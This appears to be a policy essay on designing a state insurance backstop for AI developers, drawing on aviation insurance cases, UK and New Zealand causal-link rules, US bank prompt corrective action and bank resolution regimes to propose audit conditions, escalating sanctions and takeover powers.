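These terms help an insurer price the whole policy. Novice pilots may crash more often on average, even if one can show that inexperience did not contribute to a particular crash.

A causal test may or may not suit a condition requiring security audits, depending on why the audits are useful. If they are useful because they find specific weaknesses, the test suits the condition. But if the state relies on audits mainly to tell careful developers from careless ones, an audit is more like a pilot's experience, and the state might want to enforce the condition whatever caused the accident.

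### A missed inspection in Texas

An American case closely resembles one of a skipped audit. In July 1981 a small aircraft crashed near Pampa, Texas, killing its pilot and co-owner, Hunter Puckett, and two passengers, and seriously injuring a third. The liability policy covered the aircraft only while its airworthiness certificate was in force, and the certificate had lapsed because the owners had skipped the annual inspection. The insurer asked the courts to declare that it owed nothing, although it agreed that the missed inspection had not caused the crash.

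The Supreme Court of Texas ruled against the insurer in *Puckett v. US Fire Ins. Co*. Justice Spears (1984) accepted that the policy was clear and that most courts would have enforced it, citing 12 decisions on that side and six on the other. But he held that public policy allowed the insurer to deny coverage only if the missed inspection was at least one cause of the accident. Otherwise the lapse would let the insurer collect a premium without bearing any risk. He added that an inspection had to meet hundreds of requirements, so an owner could hardly know whether the certificate was valid.

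That last argument was weak on the facts, because the other owner had testified that they put off the inspection partly because they were thinking of selling the aircraft and did not want to spend the money yet. Chief Justice Pope quoted this testimony in his dissent. He thought the condition was reasonable because its purpose was safety and an insurer is not equipped to inspect aircraft itself. He also accused the majority of writing a new clause into the contract.

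In 2008, the court declined to reconsider the rule in a dispute over a helicopter policy that required pilots to have a minimum level of experience. Justice Willett (2008) dissented in *Aig Aviation (Texas), Inc. v. Holt Helicopters, Inc*, arguing that public safety was a reason to enforce aviation conditions more strictly. He also found an earlier dissent in the same case persuasive. That dissent had called pilot experience the basis of the bargain, unlike the "technicality" in Puckett. New Zealand's exception for pilots draws much the same distinction.

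Neither Spears nor Pope discussed what a refusal to pay would mean for the passengers. On either judge's view, the insurer could have refused to pay if the missed inspection had contributed to the crash.

### Reducing the payment

Australia's Insurance Contracts Act 1984 allows partial payment of a claim. i-law's *The Law of Insurance Warranties* reproduces the main rule in section 54. An insurer may not refuse a claim merely because of something the policyholder did after taking out the policy, but it may reduce the payment by an amount that fairly represents the act's effect on its interests. Some acts fall under a separate subsection.

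Insurers have tried to avoid the section by writing a requirement into the definition of what the policy covers. Mondaq's *The enforceability of insurance* (2013) described the limits of this tactic as unresolved. The section protects policyholders and ordinarily gives injured third parties no right to sue, according to JHK Legal's *Section 54* (2015).

Even so, a reduction could help the victims of an AI accident more than it first appears. In the running example, suppose the state cut its $14bn payment by half because the skipped audit would have halved the risk. The primary insurer and the state would together pay $8bn, leaving the developer to pay $7bn. Since the developer has $8bn, the victims would receive their full $15bn. The developer would lose $7bn after any accident, so it would be willing to pay up to $140m a year for the audit.

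This works only if victims can collect from the developer. If its assets sold for $3bn instead of $8bn, the victims would be $4bn short. They would also have to wait for the developer's part of the money while its assets were sold.

### What the breach could have done

British reform took much longer. According to i-law, the Law Commission proposed a causal-link rule in 1980, but not for marine, aviation or transport insurance. In a later consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission tentatively proposed that a policyholder should be able to recover by proving that the breach probably had no connection with the loss. Parliament did not adopt a rule until the Insurance Act 2015, which uses a test close to the 1980 version.

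Section 10 of the Act suspends cover during a breach of warranty instead of ending it. A developer that missed its audit in March but passed it in May would have cover again in June. However, the insurer can still refuse to pay for a later loss resulting from something that happened during the breach. If thieves copied the developer's model in April and used it to cause an accident in June, the late audit would not restore cover for that accident.

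Section 11 goes further and can require the insurer to pay even while the breach continues. It applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The policyholder must show that breaking the term could not have increased the risk of the actual loss in the circumstances in which it happened. The government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* (2015) give the example of a flood in a house without the required window locks. The insurer should pay because the locks would not have prevented the flood damage.

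According to the same notes, an insurer can refuse a claim without a direct causal link between the breach and the loss. *Causation or correlation*, a paper on section 11, likewise distinguishes whether the breach could have increased the risk from whether the policyholder's risky behaviour was causally relevant to the loss. A policyholder may be able to show that a breach probably made no difference, but not that it could not have made a difference. The British test is therefore harder for policyholders to meet than New Zealand's.

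Section 11 also has an exception for terms "defining the risk as a whole", such as a ban on using a vehicle commercially. English courts had not yet interpreted that phrase when a Singapore court considered it, according to Mondaq's *OCBC v ArgoGlobal Underwriting*. An insurer might try to use the exception by describing its policy as cover for "audited AI developers". A backstop law could prevent this by listing the safety conditions that are subject to the causal test, whatever wording the policy uses.

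### A missing certificate

According to HSF Kramer's *First case on section 11 Insurance Act 2015*, the first judgment to consider section 11 concerned a cargo of fuel shipped from Oman in 2017. The Yemeni authorities rejected the cargo because it had begun to separate into layers. Its owner, the oil trader MOK, claimed under a policy that required a surveyor to inspect the ship's tanks and the pipelines to them and certify that they were clean. The surveyor inspected the pipelines but did not certify them until March 2023.

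In *MOK Petro Energy FZC v Argo (No 604) Limited & Ors*, Mrs Justice Dias (2024) rejected the claim for other reasons, including MOK's failure to prove that the cargo had ever met its specification. She also considered the missing certificate. MOK argued that its only breach was the lack of a document, which could hardly have caused water to contaminate the fuel. Dias held that section 11 required her to look at the whole term. A survey that complied with the term could have reduced the risk of contamination, so MOK could not have relied on the section.

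Her reading fits the opening words of the section, which concern what compliance with the term would achieve. It is less convincing for the later words, which concern the loss that actually occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. If the inspection was sound, a missing certificate could not have increased the risk of that loss. Because the claim had already failed, her view does not bind later courts.

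If courts followed it, the outcome of a very large claim could depend on how an AI safety condition was worded. Suppose one clause required a developer to pass an audit and file the report within 30 days. A developer that passed but filed on day 31 could lose its cover after a security accident, even though filing late had no effect on the model. Legislators could put the audit and the report in separate terms, or state that only the particular breach counts.

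### False statements in the application

Causal-link rules apply to broken conditions and may not cover a false statement made to obtain the policy. Spears distinguished Puckett from an earlier Texas case about a man who had misstated his health when he applied for life insurance. The insurer in that case did not have to show that the illness had contributed to his death, because it would never have issued the policy if it had known the truth.

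New Zealand's 1977 Act also treats the two separately. An insurer can cancel a policy over a false statement only if the statement was substantially incorrect and would have influenced a prudent insurer's decision about whether to offer the cover or what to charge for it. The statement need not be connected to the loss. Under the 2024 Act, remedies for false statements will generally be proportionate. For example, if a consumer's honest mistake led the insurer to charge too little, the insurer may reduce the payout in proportion. If the false statement was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can cancel the contract and keep the premiums.

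The difference could matter greatly in cyber insurance. An application might ask whether all employees need a second form of identification, besides a password, to log in. Suppose a company wrongly answers yes, and hackers then get in through an unrelated software flaw. If the policy made the second check a condition, a causal-link rule could still let the company claim. But the insurer might instead argue that the false answer made the whole policy void.

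An insurer for AI developers could likewise turn each safety condition into a question on the application form. A backstop law would therefore also need to limit when an insurer can refuse to pay victims because the developer made false statements, as the *Fidelidade* ruling does in European motor insurance.

### Three tests for one skipped audit

The table applies three tests to the developer in the running example. One test lets the state refuse to pay after any breach, another only after a breach that could have raised the risk, and the third only after a breach that caused the loss. The first three accidents follow a skipped audit. In the last accident, the developer passed the audit but filed the report late.

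| What happened | Any breach | Could have raised the risk | Caused the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves enter through a weakness that the audit would have found | State refuses | State refuses | State refuses |
| Thieves use one employee's stolen password, and the audit would have checked only a tenth of accounts | State refuses | State refuses | State pays |
| The model gives engineers the wrong figures for a bridge | State refuses | State pays | State pays |
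| Thieves break in after the developer passes the audit but files the report late | State refuses | State refuses, on Dias's reading | State pays |

In the second accident, there is a 90% chance that the auditors would have missed the stolen password. The developer can therefore show that skipping the audit probably did not cause the loss, but cannot rule out that the audit would have made a difference.

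Each time the state pays, the victims receive $15bn instead of $9bn. The developer also keeps its $8bn, which weakens its reason to buy the audit. If half of an unaudited developer's accidents are like the first in the table, a quarter like the second and a quarter like the third, the audit would still cut the yearly risk from 2% to about 1%.

| Test | Yearly chance of an accident without cover | Most the developer would pay for a yearly audit |
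|---|---|---|
| Any breach | 2% | $160m |
| Breach that could have raised the risk | 1.5% | $120m |
| Breach that caused the loss | 1% | $80m |

If the audit costs $100m, the developer will buy it under the first two tests but skip it under the third. The third test protects victims best after an accident, but it therefore leaves them worse off beforehand, with a 1% chance each year of an accident that leaves them $6bn short. Under the first two tests, which are stricter, the developer complies and the state pays for any accident that still happens.

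This result depends on the price of the audit. At $70m, the developer would buy it under all three tests. The third test also does more good when a developer breaks a condition by mistake, since a harsher penalty might not have prevented the mistake.

### Proving what an audit would have changed

The table assumes that everyone knows what happened. After a real AI accident, investigators would have to work out what a missed audit would have found. The developer might have changed its model since then, or a customer might have used it with unusual settings. The same request can also produce different answers, so repeating it may not reproduce the failure.

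Without better evidence, a court might turn to statistics. When an accident follows a skipped audit, the probability that the audit would have prevented it equals the share of the risk that the audit removes, the same fraction that set the cap on recourse. In the running example this is exactly 50%, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. Under New Zealand's rule that would be the developer, and the state could refuse to pay victims the missing $6bn. Texas puts the burden on the insurer, so under a similar rule the state would have to pay.

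Now suppose the audit cuts the risk only from 2% to 1.2%. The probability that it would have prevented a given accident falls to 40%, so the developer could argue after every accident that skipping the audit probably did not cause it. The developer might win every time, even though the audit would have prevented four in ten of the accidents. A court could avoid this by treating the lost chance to prevent an accident as a contribution to it.

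A developer might also skip two safeguards, each of which would independently have removed 40% of the risk. Either one alone probably would not have prevented the accident, but both together would have removed 64% of the risk, so they probably would have prevented it. The law should therefore make courts consider all of a developer's breaches together.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because it holds its model's records and knows why it skipped the audit. But a failed developer may have no staff left to argue the case, and the burden could then fall on its victims. New Zealand's bill lets victims claim from an insolvent policyholder's insurer, but the insurer keeps most of the defences it had against the policyholder. Victims would have to prove that a missed audit played no part in the accident, without having seen the developer's records. The bill also gives them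 no right to claim from a reinsurer.

The law could require the state to prove a link between the breach and the loss before refusing to pay victims, and require the developer to disprove that link to avoid repaying the state.

### When the breach did cause the accident

A causal-link rule does not protect victims when the breach is clearly linked to the loss, whichever side bears the burden of proof. If thieves entered through a weakness that the audit would have found, the victims in the running example would lose $6bn, the same as under the old warranty rule.

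Victims could defeat their own claim on the insurance. To win damages for negligence, they normally have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused their losses. If the careless act was skipping the audit, the same evidence would prove the link that lets the state refuse to pay, and they would collect only $9bn of a $15bn judgment. They would collect more if they could blame the accident on something that did not breach the policy, such as the developer ignoring a warning.

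A pay-first rule avoids this problem because it protects victims even when the link is proved. The causal test could still determine whether the developer must repay the state. If the developer had to repay only when the skipped audit caused the accident, it would pay up to $80m a year for the audit, as in the second table. A fine of $70m for every missed audit would raise that to $150m, the audit's full value to society, provided the regulator always found the breach.

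## Escalating sanctions on weak banks, from 1991

Recourse and causal-link rules apply only after an accident. American bank supervisors try to act earlier, by restricting a bank more tightly as it weakens. In 1991 Congress required this approach, called prompt corrective action, after a decade in which supervisors had let hundreds of insolvent lenders stay open.

### The price of waiting

The lenders were savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took in savings and lent the money to homebuyers. A federal insurer guaranteed their deposits. Most of their mortgages paid fixed rates, so when interest rates soared around 1980, many thrifts paid savers more than they earned from borrowers. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures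 bank deposits. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25bn. The whole crisis eventually cost about $160bn.

The thrifts' insurer had only $6.3bn in reserve, too little to close them all. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Officials cut the capital that thrifts had to hold from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. (Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners after a lender paid its debts.) They also loosened the accounting rules. A thrift that took over a failing rival with assets worth $80,000 and deposits of $100,000 could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill, and take up to 40 years to write it off.

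Interest rates did fall, but many thrifts never recovered. DeGennaro and Thomson's *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (1992) examined the 996 thrifts that did not meet capital standards at the end of 1979, including those that later recovered. It found that closing the failures eventually cost more than twice as much as prompt intervention would have, even after adjusting for the passage of time. This is better evidence about delay than the jump from $25bn to $160bn, because the larger figure includes thrifts that were still solvent in 1982.

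DeGennaro and Thomson also pointed out that waiting was a bad bet for taxpayers, because the government bore the loss if a thrift failed, while the owners kept the gains if it recovered. According to *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L*, delay also hurt careful competitors by reducing the profits of surviving thrifts, while the failure to record losses protected the careers of senior officials.

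The officials running an AI backstop would be similarly tempted to ignore a breach. In the running example, a developer that skips its audit still has a 98% chance of getting through the year without an accident, so an official who ignored the breach would usually look sensible.

Supervisors of ordinary banks were also slow to use their powers. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet capital standards. In about half, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Supervisors preferred to work informally with banks. In related testimony (GAO's *Bank Supervision*), the office judged that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. It proposed a "tripwire system" that would force supervisors to act when a bank showed specified signs of trouble.

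### Five levels of capital

Congress passed a version of this idea in December 1991, but tied it mainly to capital. The table gives the thresholds for national banks as of July 2026, from the eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*. The first three ratios compare different kinds of capital with the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. Common equity, the narrowest kind, consists mostly of shareholders' money and retained profits. The leverage ratio does not adjust for risk.

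| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

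The fifth category, critically undercapitalized, applies when a bank's tangible equity (broadly, its capital without items such as goodwill) is at most 2% of its total assets. A bank must pass every test to count as well or adequately capitalized. The largest banks face an extra leverage test.

The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, bars any bank from paying a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. The restrictions then tighten at each level:

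1. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that it will follow the plan, at a cost of up to 5% of the bank's assets. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank generally cannot grow, buy other companies or enter new lines of business. The supervisor may also use measures from the next level.
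2. For a significantly undercapitalized bank, the supervisor must choose at least one measure from a list. It can make the bank raise money, merge, give up risky activities or dismiss its executives. The bank also needs permission to pay its senior executives bonuses. An undercapitalized bank that fails to produce or follow an acceptable plan gets the same treatment.
3. Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, the supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank, or to take some other action. To choose another action, it must explain in writing why that would work better and get the FDIC's agreement.

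The supervisor must renew any such exception every 90 days. If the bank's capital is still critically low, on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it fell to that level, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. The only exception is if the bank meets strict conditions, such as being solvent and either profitable or improving, and two agency heads certify that they do not expect it to fail.

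These deadlines constrain the supervisor as much as the bank. If a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50m, an inspector general must also investigate how the supervisor handled it, and the public can ask for the report. A backstop law could treat missed audits the same way. Each sanction would start automatically unless a named official published a reason to postpone it, and any postponement would expire after 90 days.

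Supervisors can also act on dangers that do not show up in a bank's capital. If they give a bank a chance to be heard and then find it in an unsafe condition, they may treat it as if it were one category lower. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, they cannot use this power to move a bank into the critical category, so bad management alone cannot trigger the 90-day deadline.

### Ending insurance without abandoning depositors

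The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance for unsafe practices or legal violations. Under the U.S. Code (2011), it must first notify the bank's main supervisor, normally at least 30 days before telling the bank it intends to end the insurance.

Ending cover immediately would harm the depositors, who did not run the bank. The law therefore requires the bank to notify each of them, and keeps their existing insured deposits insured for six months to two years, as the FDIC decides. Under the text published by the Federal Reserve, the protected amount falls as depositors withdraw money. If a customer has $100,000 in the bank on the day it loses its insurance and then withdraws $30,000, the other $70,000 remains insured. If she later puts $20,000 back, that money is not insured.

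Losing its insurance still hurts the bank, because few people want to put new money into an uninsured bank. But existing customers have time to leave, so the sanction falls on the bank's future business and spares people who relied on its insurance.

An AI backstop could make the same distinction between a developer's earlier deployments and its new ones. If the state excluded the developer in June, it would still pay for an accident that a model released in March caused in September. But two years of continuing cover might be too short. A depositor can move her money quickly. Someone who lives near a chemical plant may not know that an AI system helps to control it, and could not remove the system if they did. Faulty code from the March model might go unnoticed in a company's software for several years. Cover should therefore depend on when the developer released the model, however long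 the harm takes to appear.

People can avoid an uninsured bank, but they cannot easily avoid accidents caused by an uninsured AI system. An excluded developer would therefore also have to stop releasing models until it regained cover.

### Evidence from good years and bad

Prompt corrective action seems to have changed how banks behaved before they got into trouble. Aggarwal and Jacques (1998) estimated its effects on capital and risk together, because a bank that holds more capital might also make riskier loans. They concluded that it led banks to raise their capital and operate more safely, according to American Banker's *Corrective Action Rules Working, Study Finds*. Banks' equity capital rose 28% in the two years after Congress passed the law.

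Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004, but the law's effect is hard to isolate because the economy was also improving. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) attributed the fall to favourable economic conditions. The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the law's first serious test.

The results were poor. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. GAO found that 270 of them failed, 223 were still in difficulty at the end of the period, and 46 had closed with little or no loss to the insurance fund. Only 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without ever falling into those categories.

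All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that had not gone through the process. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

That comparison probably understates the value of the rules, because it covers only banks that failed and leaves out any that stayed healthy to avoid the restrictions. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than they must so that they avoid the restrictions. They also said that the 90-day rule gave buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led to higher bids. For an AI backstop, this suggests that escalating sanctions may do more to keep sound developers from weakening than to rescue one already in serious trouble.

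The main weakness was that the sanctions depended on a bank's capital, which falls only when the bank records its losses, and that may be long after it has made the bad loans. By the end of 2007, unpaid and other troubled loans had reached 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 1% at healthy banks. Supervisors often knew about the danger. More than 80% of the failed banks that GAO checked had been on a watch list, typically for almost two years. Yet in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or hit the capital trigger.

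The same thing happened at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which both failed in March 2023. Supervisors had identified problems at both banks as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action against either, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The two failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $3.2bn. Both banks had risky business strategies and were bad at managing their liquidity, which is their ability to find cash when customers want it. Capital ratios do not directly measure liquidity.

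GAO has asked Congress to consider triggers based on other signs of danger, such as poor management or too much exposure to interest rate changes. The Federal Reserve was already legally required to write a rule on earlier intervention. That rule should have taken effect in January 2012 but was still unfinished in November 2024, so giving officials the power to act early is evidently not enough to make them use it.

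### A ladder for the developer

An AI law could start with small sanctions that the developer can easily reverse and end with exclusion. The timetable below is invented, except for the 45 days for a plan, which comes from the bank rules.

| Time since the missed audit | Sanction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Notice, with 45 days to submit a plan and 90 days to pass the audit | Lets the developer correct a mistake |
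| 90 days | Higher premium | Charges for the extra risk |
| 180 days | Larger retained loss | Puts more of the owners' money at stake |
| 270 days | Limits on new deployments | Stops the risk from growing |
| 360 days | Exclusion, with continuing cover for earlier deployments | Ends support for new business without abandoning past victims |

At all five steps, the state would pay victims first and then seek recourse. The notice period should be short, because the audit halves the chance of a $15bn accident. Each month without the audit adds about $12.5m of expected harm, or about $37m over three months. To stop developers from waiting until the last day, the state could backdate the higher premium to the day of the missed audit.

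The premium should depend on how much the state could recover. If the developer passes its audit, the state has a 1% chance each year of paying $14bn, an expected cost of $140m. If the developer skips the audit and its assets would sell for only $3bn, the state has a 2% chance of losing $11bn, an expected cost of $220m a year. An extra premium of $80m would cover the difference. For the start-up with $1bn, the extra premium would be $120m. That is more than the $100m audit costs, whereas recourse alone gave the start-up an incentive of only $20m, so the higher premium would change its decision.

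A retained loss is the part of an accident's cost that the developer must bear. If the state subtracted it from the compensation, victims would again depend on the developer's ability to pay. The state could instead require the developer's owners to deposit $2bn of new money. After any accident, the state would pay the victims in full and take the deposit, whether or not the missed audit caused the accident. If the developer's other assets sold for $3bn, the state would recover $5bn, and its final cost would fall from $11bn to $9bn. Bank supervisors can likewise make a weak bank raise money from investors. A developer that could not find investors would move straight to the next step.

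Limits on new deployments reduce the danger itself. If half of the developer's 2% risk came from models it planned to release that year, blocking them would prevent $150m of expected harm, as much as the audit would. The limits would also hurt a developer with no money left to lose. The law would have to allow security fixes, since a ban on every change to a model would leave known weaknesses in place.

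At the last step, the state would stop covering new deployments and the developer would have to stop releasing new models. The developer would keep paying premiums for its earlier models, and the primary insurer would have to maintain its own $1bn of cover. Because those models might still earn large profits, exclusion would hurt a developer most if it depended on new releases to keep its customers. It is uncertain whether a government would take this step against an important company. Some officials told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive help or extra time.

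Disputes would arise over which version of a model caused an accident. Suppose a developer released a model in March, lost its cover in June and illegally updated the model in July. If the model caused an accident in September, the state might blame the update. Victims could not easily prove otherwise, so the state should pay them and use the illegal update as a ground for recovering the money from the developer.

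The developer should also have to comply for a sustained period before the sanctions reset. Otherwise it could pass an audit on day 359, skip the next one and get another year of mild sanctions. In banking, a parent company's guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized for four quarters in a row. An AI law might require the developer to pass two audits in a row before a new breach counts as a first offence.

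### No capital ratio for safety

The timetable bases the severity of the sanction on the length of the breach, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A careful developer might be six months late because no auditor was available, while another might be a week late and have left its most powerful model almost unprotected.

Bank supervisors have a number that they can compare across banks and track each quarter. The nearest equivalent for the developer would be its net assets divided by the harm from a large accident, which is $8bn over $15bn, or 53%. That ratio measures how much of the harm the developer could pay for but not how likely the accident is, so a rich developer could score well while ignoring every safety rule.

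Regulators could instead count the serious weaknesses that a developer has left unfixed, or measure how quickly it detects a simulated break-in. Each measure would cover only part of the risk, and regulators would have little evidence for setting thresholds. GAO could test its warning signs against 295 bank failures. A model combining several of those signs gave banks that had escaped the capital trigger an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. No comparable record of AI catastrophes exists, and with only a handful of large developers, one would build up slowly even after accidents began.

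Any threshold will therefore produce mistakes. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous developers but also 20% of safe ones. If five of the six developers are safe, each review will, on average, wrongly flag one of them. That would be tolerable if the only consequence were a notice and a second inspection, but not if it were exclusion. It makes sense to set a low threshold for the first step and to require stronger evidence and a hearing before the last two.

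The thresholds would also need to be hard for officials to weaken. When the thrifts could not meet their capital requirement, officials lowered it and let them count goodwill as capital. If an important developer were about to fail its audit, officials could most easily avoid a confrontation by relaxing the audit. The law could require a public explanation and a delay before any weaker standard took effect.

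## Bank resolution after 2008

Sanctions will not prevent every failure, so regulators also need a way to deal with firms that fail. Resolution is an official procedure that makes a failed firm's owners and creditors bear its losses while its important services continue. It could also help a state recover more from a developer in breach, because a working business usually sells for more than its separate parts.

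In the running example, the state has paid the victims $14bn. If it sells the developer as a working business for $8bn, it bears the remaining $6bn. If the business closes and its parts sell for only $4bn, the state bears $10bn.

### Saving the customers without the owners

In the 2008 financial crisis, American authorities had few ways to handle the failure of a large financial group. The FDIC could take over an insured bank, but not its parent company or the group's other businesses, according to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024). A government that wanted to protect the group's customers might therefore have to rescue the whole group, including its owners.

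Suppose a group has assets worth $90bn and owes $80bn to customers and $15bn to bondholders. It is $5bn short, so its shares should be worthless. If the government gives it $10bn, the customers and bondholders are safe, but the shareholders now own a company worth $5bn.

Resolution would instead move the $90bn of assets and the $80bn debt to customers into a new company. The bondholders would exchange their $15bn claim for the new company's shares, worth $10bn. The old owners would get nothing, and the government would not have to put in any money.

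### Resolution in the United States

Congress created a procedure like this in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It covers financial companies other than insured banks, which remain under older rules. The FDIC's plan for a large banking group has four steps:

1. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC recommend resolution, each by a two-thirds vote of its board. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then find that the company is in default or close to it, that no private solution is available and that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, among other things. If the company objects, a court has 24 hours to review limited parts of the decision.
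2. The FDIC takes control of the parent company and moves its subsidiaries and most of its other assets to a temporary "bridge" company. It appoints a new board and chief executive, removes the managers responsible for the failure and keeps most other staff. The subsidiaries stay open.
3. The parent's shareholders and unsecured creditors stay behind, with claims on whatever the business turns out to be worth.
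4. The FDIC sells the business, or gives the creditors shares and bonds in its successor. It expects the process to take at least nine months.

The statute, published by govinfo, sets the order in which claims are paid. The receiver's expenses come first, followed by money owed to the United States and then a limited amount of wages and staff benefits. General creditors come next, followed by creditors who agreed to a lower rank, then senior executives' unpaid salaries and bonuses, and finally shareholders.

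Creditors also have a safeguard, often called the "no creditor worse off" rule. Each must receive at least as much as they would have in an ordinary liquidation.

Two other powers would be useful against an AI developer in breach. The receiver can undo certain transfers the company made in the two years before it failed, which would help if a developer had moved its assets into related companies. It can also sue directors and officers for gross negligence.

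A failed group may need cash while the FDIC reorganises it. The Treasury can lend against the group's assets, and if those assets do not raise enough to repay the loan, large financial companies must pay the difference. The law also requires the FDIC to act to protect financial stability, not to preserve the company. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a government to disguise a rescue of a favoured developer as resolution.

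Nobody had used Title II by April 2024, so the FDIC's plan is still only a plan.

### Europe's ranking of creditors

The EU adopted its own framework in *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). When a bank fails, officials decide whether the public interest calls for resolution or the bank can go through ordinary insolvency. In resolution, they can transfer its business to a buyer or a bridge company, or "bail in" its creditors by cancelling their claims or converting them into shares.

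Depositors rank above ordinary creditors. According to Clifford Chance's *New EU rules on bank crisis management and deposit insurance (Part 2)* (2026), the order is:

1. insured deposits, normally up to €100,000 for each depositor
2. the rest of the deposits of individuals and of small and medium-sized businesses
3. most other deposits, such as those of large companies
4. ordinary unsecured claims.

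Member states can currently choose whether to give the third group any priority. A reform published in April 2026 will require them to give it priority, generally from May 2028.

Where depositors rank in a liquidation affects how easily officials can protect them. If depositors and bondholders ranked equally, and officials made only the bondholders bear losses, the bondholders could demand compensation on the grounds that they would have done better in a liquidation. Clifford Chance expects fewer such claims when depositors rank higher.

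The law firm Freshfields says that Europe's bank resolution framework was "seldom resorted to" and that governments typically handled the failure of smaller banks through national measures that relied on taxpayers' money. An AI law would face the same risk unless it required officials to explain why they chose a rescue over resolution.

### Two failures in 2023

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American officials protected all its depositors but not its shareholders, who lost their investment. The officials relied on an exception in the older rules for insured banks. The FDIC explains that this exception allows a method that costs its insurance fund more if doing so prevents serious harm to the financial system.

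Customers and owners therefore fared differently, as the reforms intended. But the protection also extended to large depositors who had chosen to keep more in the bank than the insurance covered. Accident victims have a stronger case for protection, because most never chose to deal with the developer.

Credit Suisse, a much larger Swiss bank, needed rescuing the same spring. The Swiss government used emergency powers to arrange for UBS, a rival bank, to take it over. Shareholders received something for their shares, but holders of its "additional tier 1" (AT1) bonds lost their entire investment. Investors in such bonds accept that they may lose their money if the bank gets into serious trouble, but they normally expect shareholders to lose theirs first.

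The bondholders went to court, and by October 2025 a Swiss court had cancelled the write-down that the financial regulator FINMA had ordered. Clancy and Wilkes (2025) reported in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* that the ruling might leave UBS with billions in liabilities or with none.

The Swiss and American governments' courts have since ruled on several related cases, mostly in Switzerland's favour:

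- In July 2026 a New York appeals court rejected an appeal by bondholders who had sued Switzerland, as Frank (2026), in *CS-Übernahme*, reported.
- In a decision that Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, analysed that September, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers and dismissed a claim for compensation from the state. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) described the court's view of those powers as broad, though with a reservation.
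- In October the same court held that the finance ministry had lawfully cut or cancelled bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026).

None of these rulings settled the bondholders' main case, which was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). More than three years after the rescue, it was unclear who would finally bear the loss on the bonds. A state that reinsures AI developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by setting in law, before any accident, the order in which parties bear losses.

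### Taking over an AI developer

An AI developer is not a financial company, so a government would need a new law to put one through resolution. The trigger may be the hardest part to copy, because a bank's debts are already on its books, while the claims from an AI accident might take years to settle.

Suppose officials estimate the harm at $15bn, take over the developer and sell it for $8bn. Courts later put the harm at $6bn. The primary insurer covers $1bn of that, so the developer owed $5bn and was solvent all along. Its owners should receive the remaining $3bn of the sale price, and more if the hurried sale raised less than the developer was worth. Title II generally limits people harmed by the receiver's decisions to money damages, so the owners could not reverse the sale.

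Officials could reduce this risk by taking temporary control and delaying the sale until a court had estimated the claims. But staff and customers would be more likely to leave the longer the sale was delayed.

#### Contracts and staff

Title II would help a receiver keep a developer's computing contracts. For 90 days after the takeover, most suppliers cannot end a contract without the receiver's consent. The receiver can also cancel burdensome contracts and pay only for the supplier's direct losses, not lost profits.

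The rules for cancelling the developer's contracts could matter as much as the sale price. Suppose the developer has promised to buy $2bn of computing power a year for five years, and the buyer of the business needs only half of it. The receiver could keep half and cancel the rest if the law let it split the contract, or if the developer had divided the purchase between two contracts. Without a limit on damages, the supplier might claim much of the cancelled $5bn and compete with the state for the developer's assets. Suppliers would probably respond to a limit on damages by asking for larger deposits.

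No law can similarly stop the staff from leaving, but the receiver could offer them bonuses to stay. Bonuses totalling $200m would pay for themselves if they preserved more than a twentieth of the $4bn difference between the two sale prices.

#### Keeping a dangerous system running

Bank resolution aims to keep services going, but an AI model that has just caused a $15bn accident might cause another. The receiver would need the power to switch the model off, even if that reduced the price of the business. If switching it off cut the price from $8bn to $5bn, the state would bear $9bn instead of $6bn.

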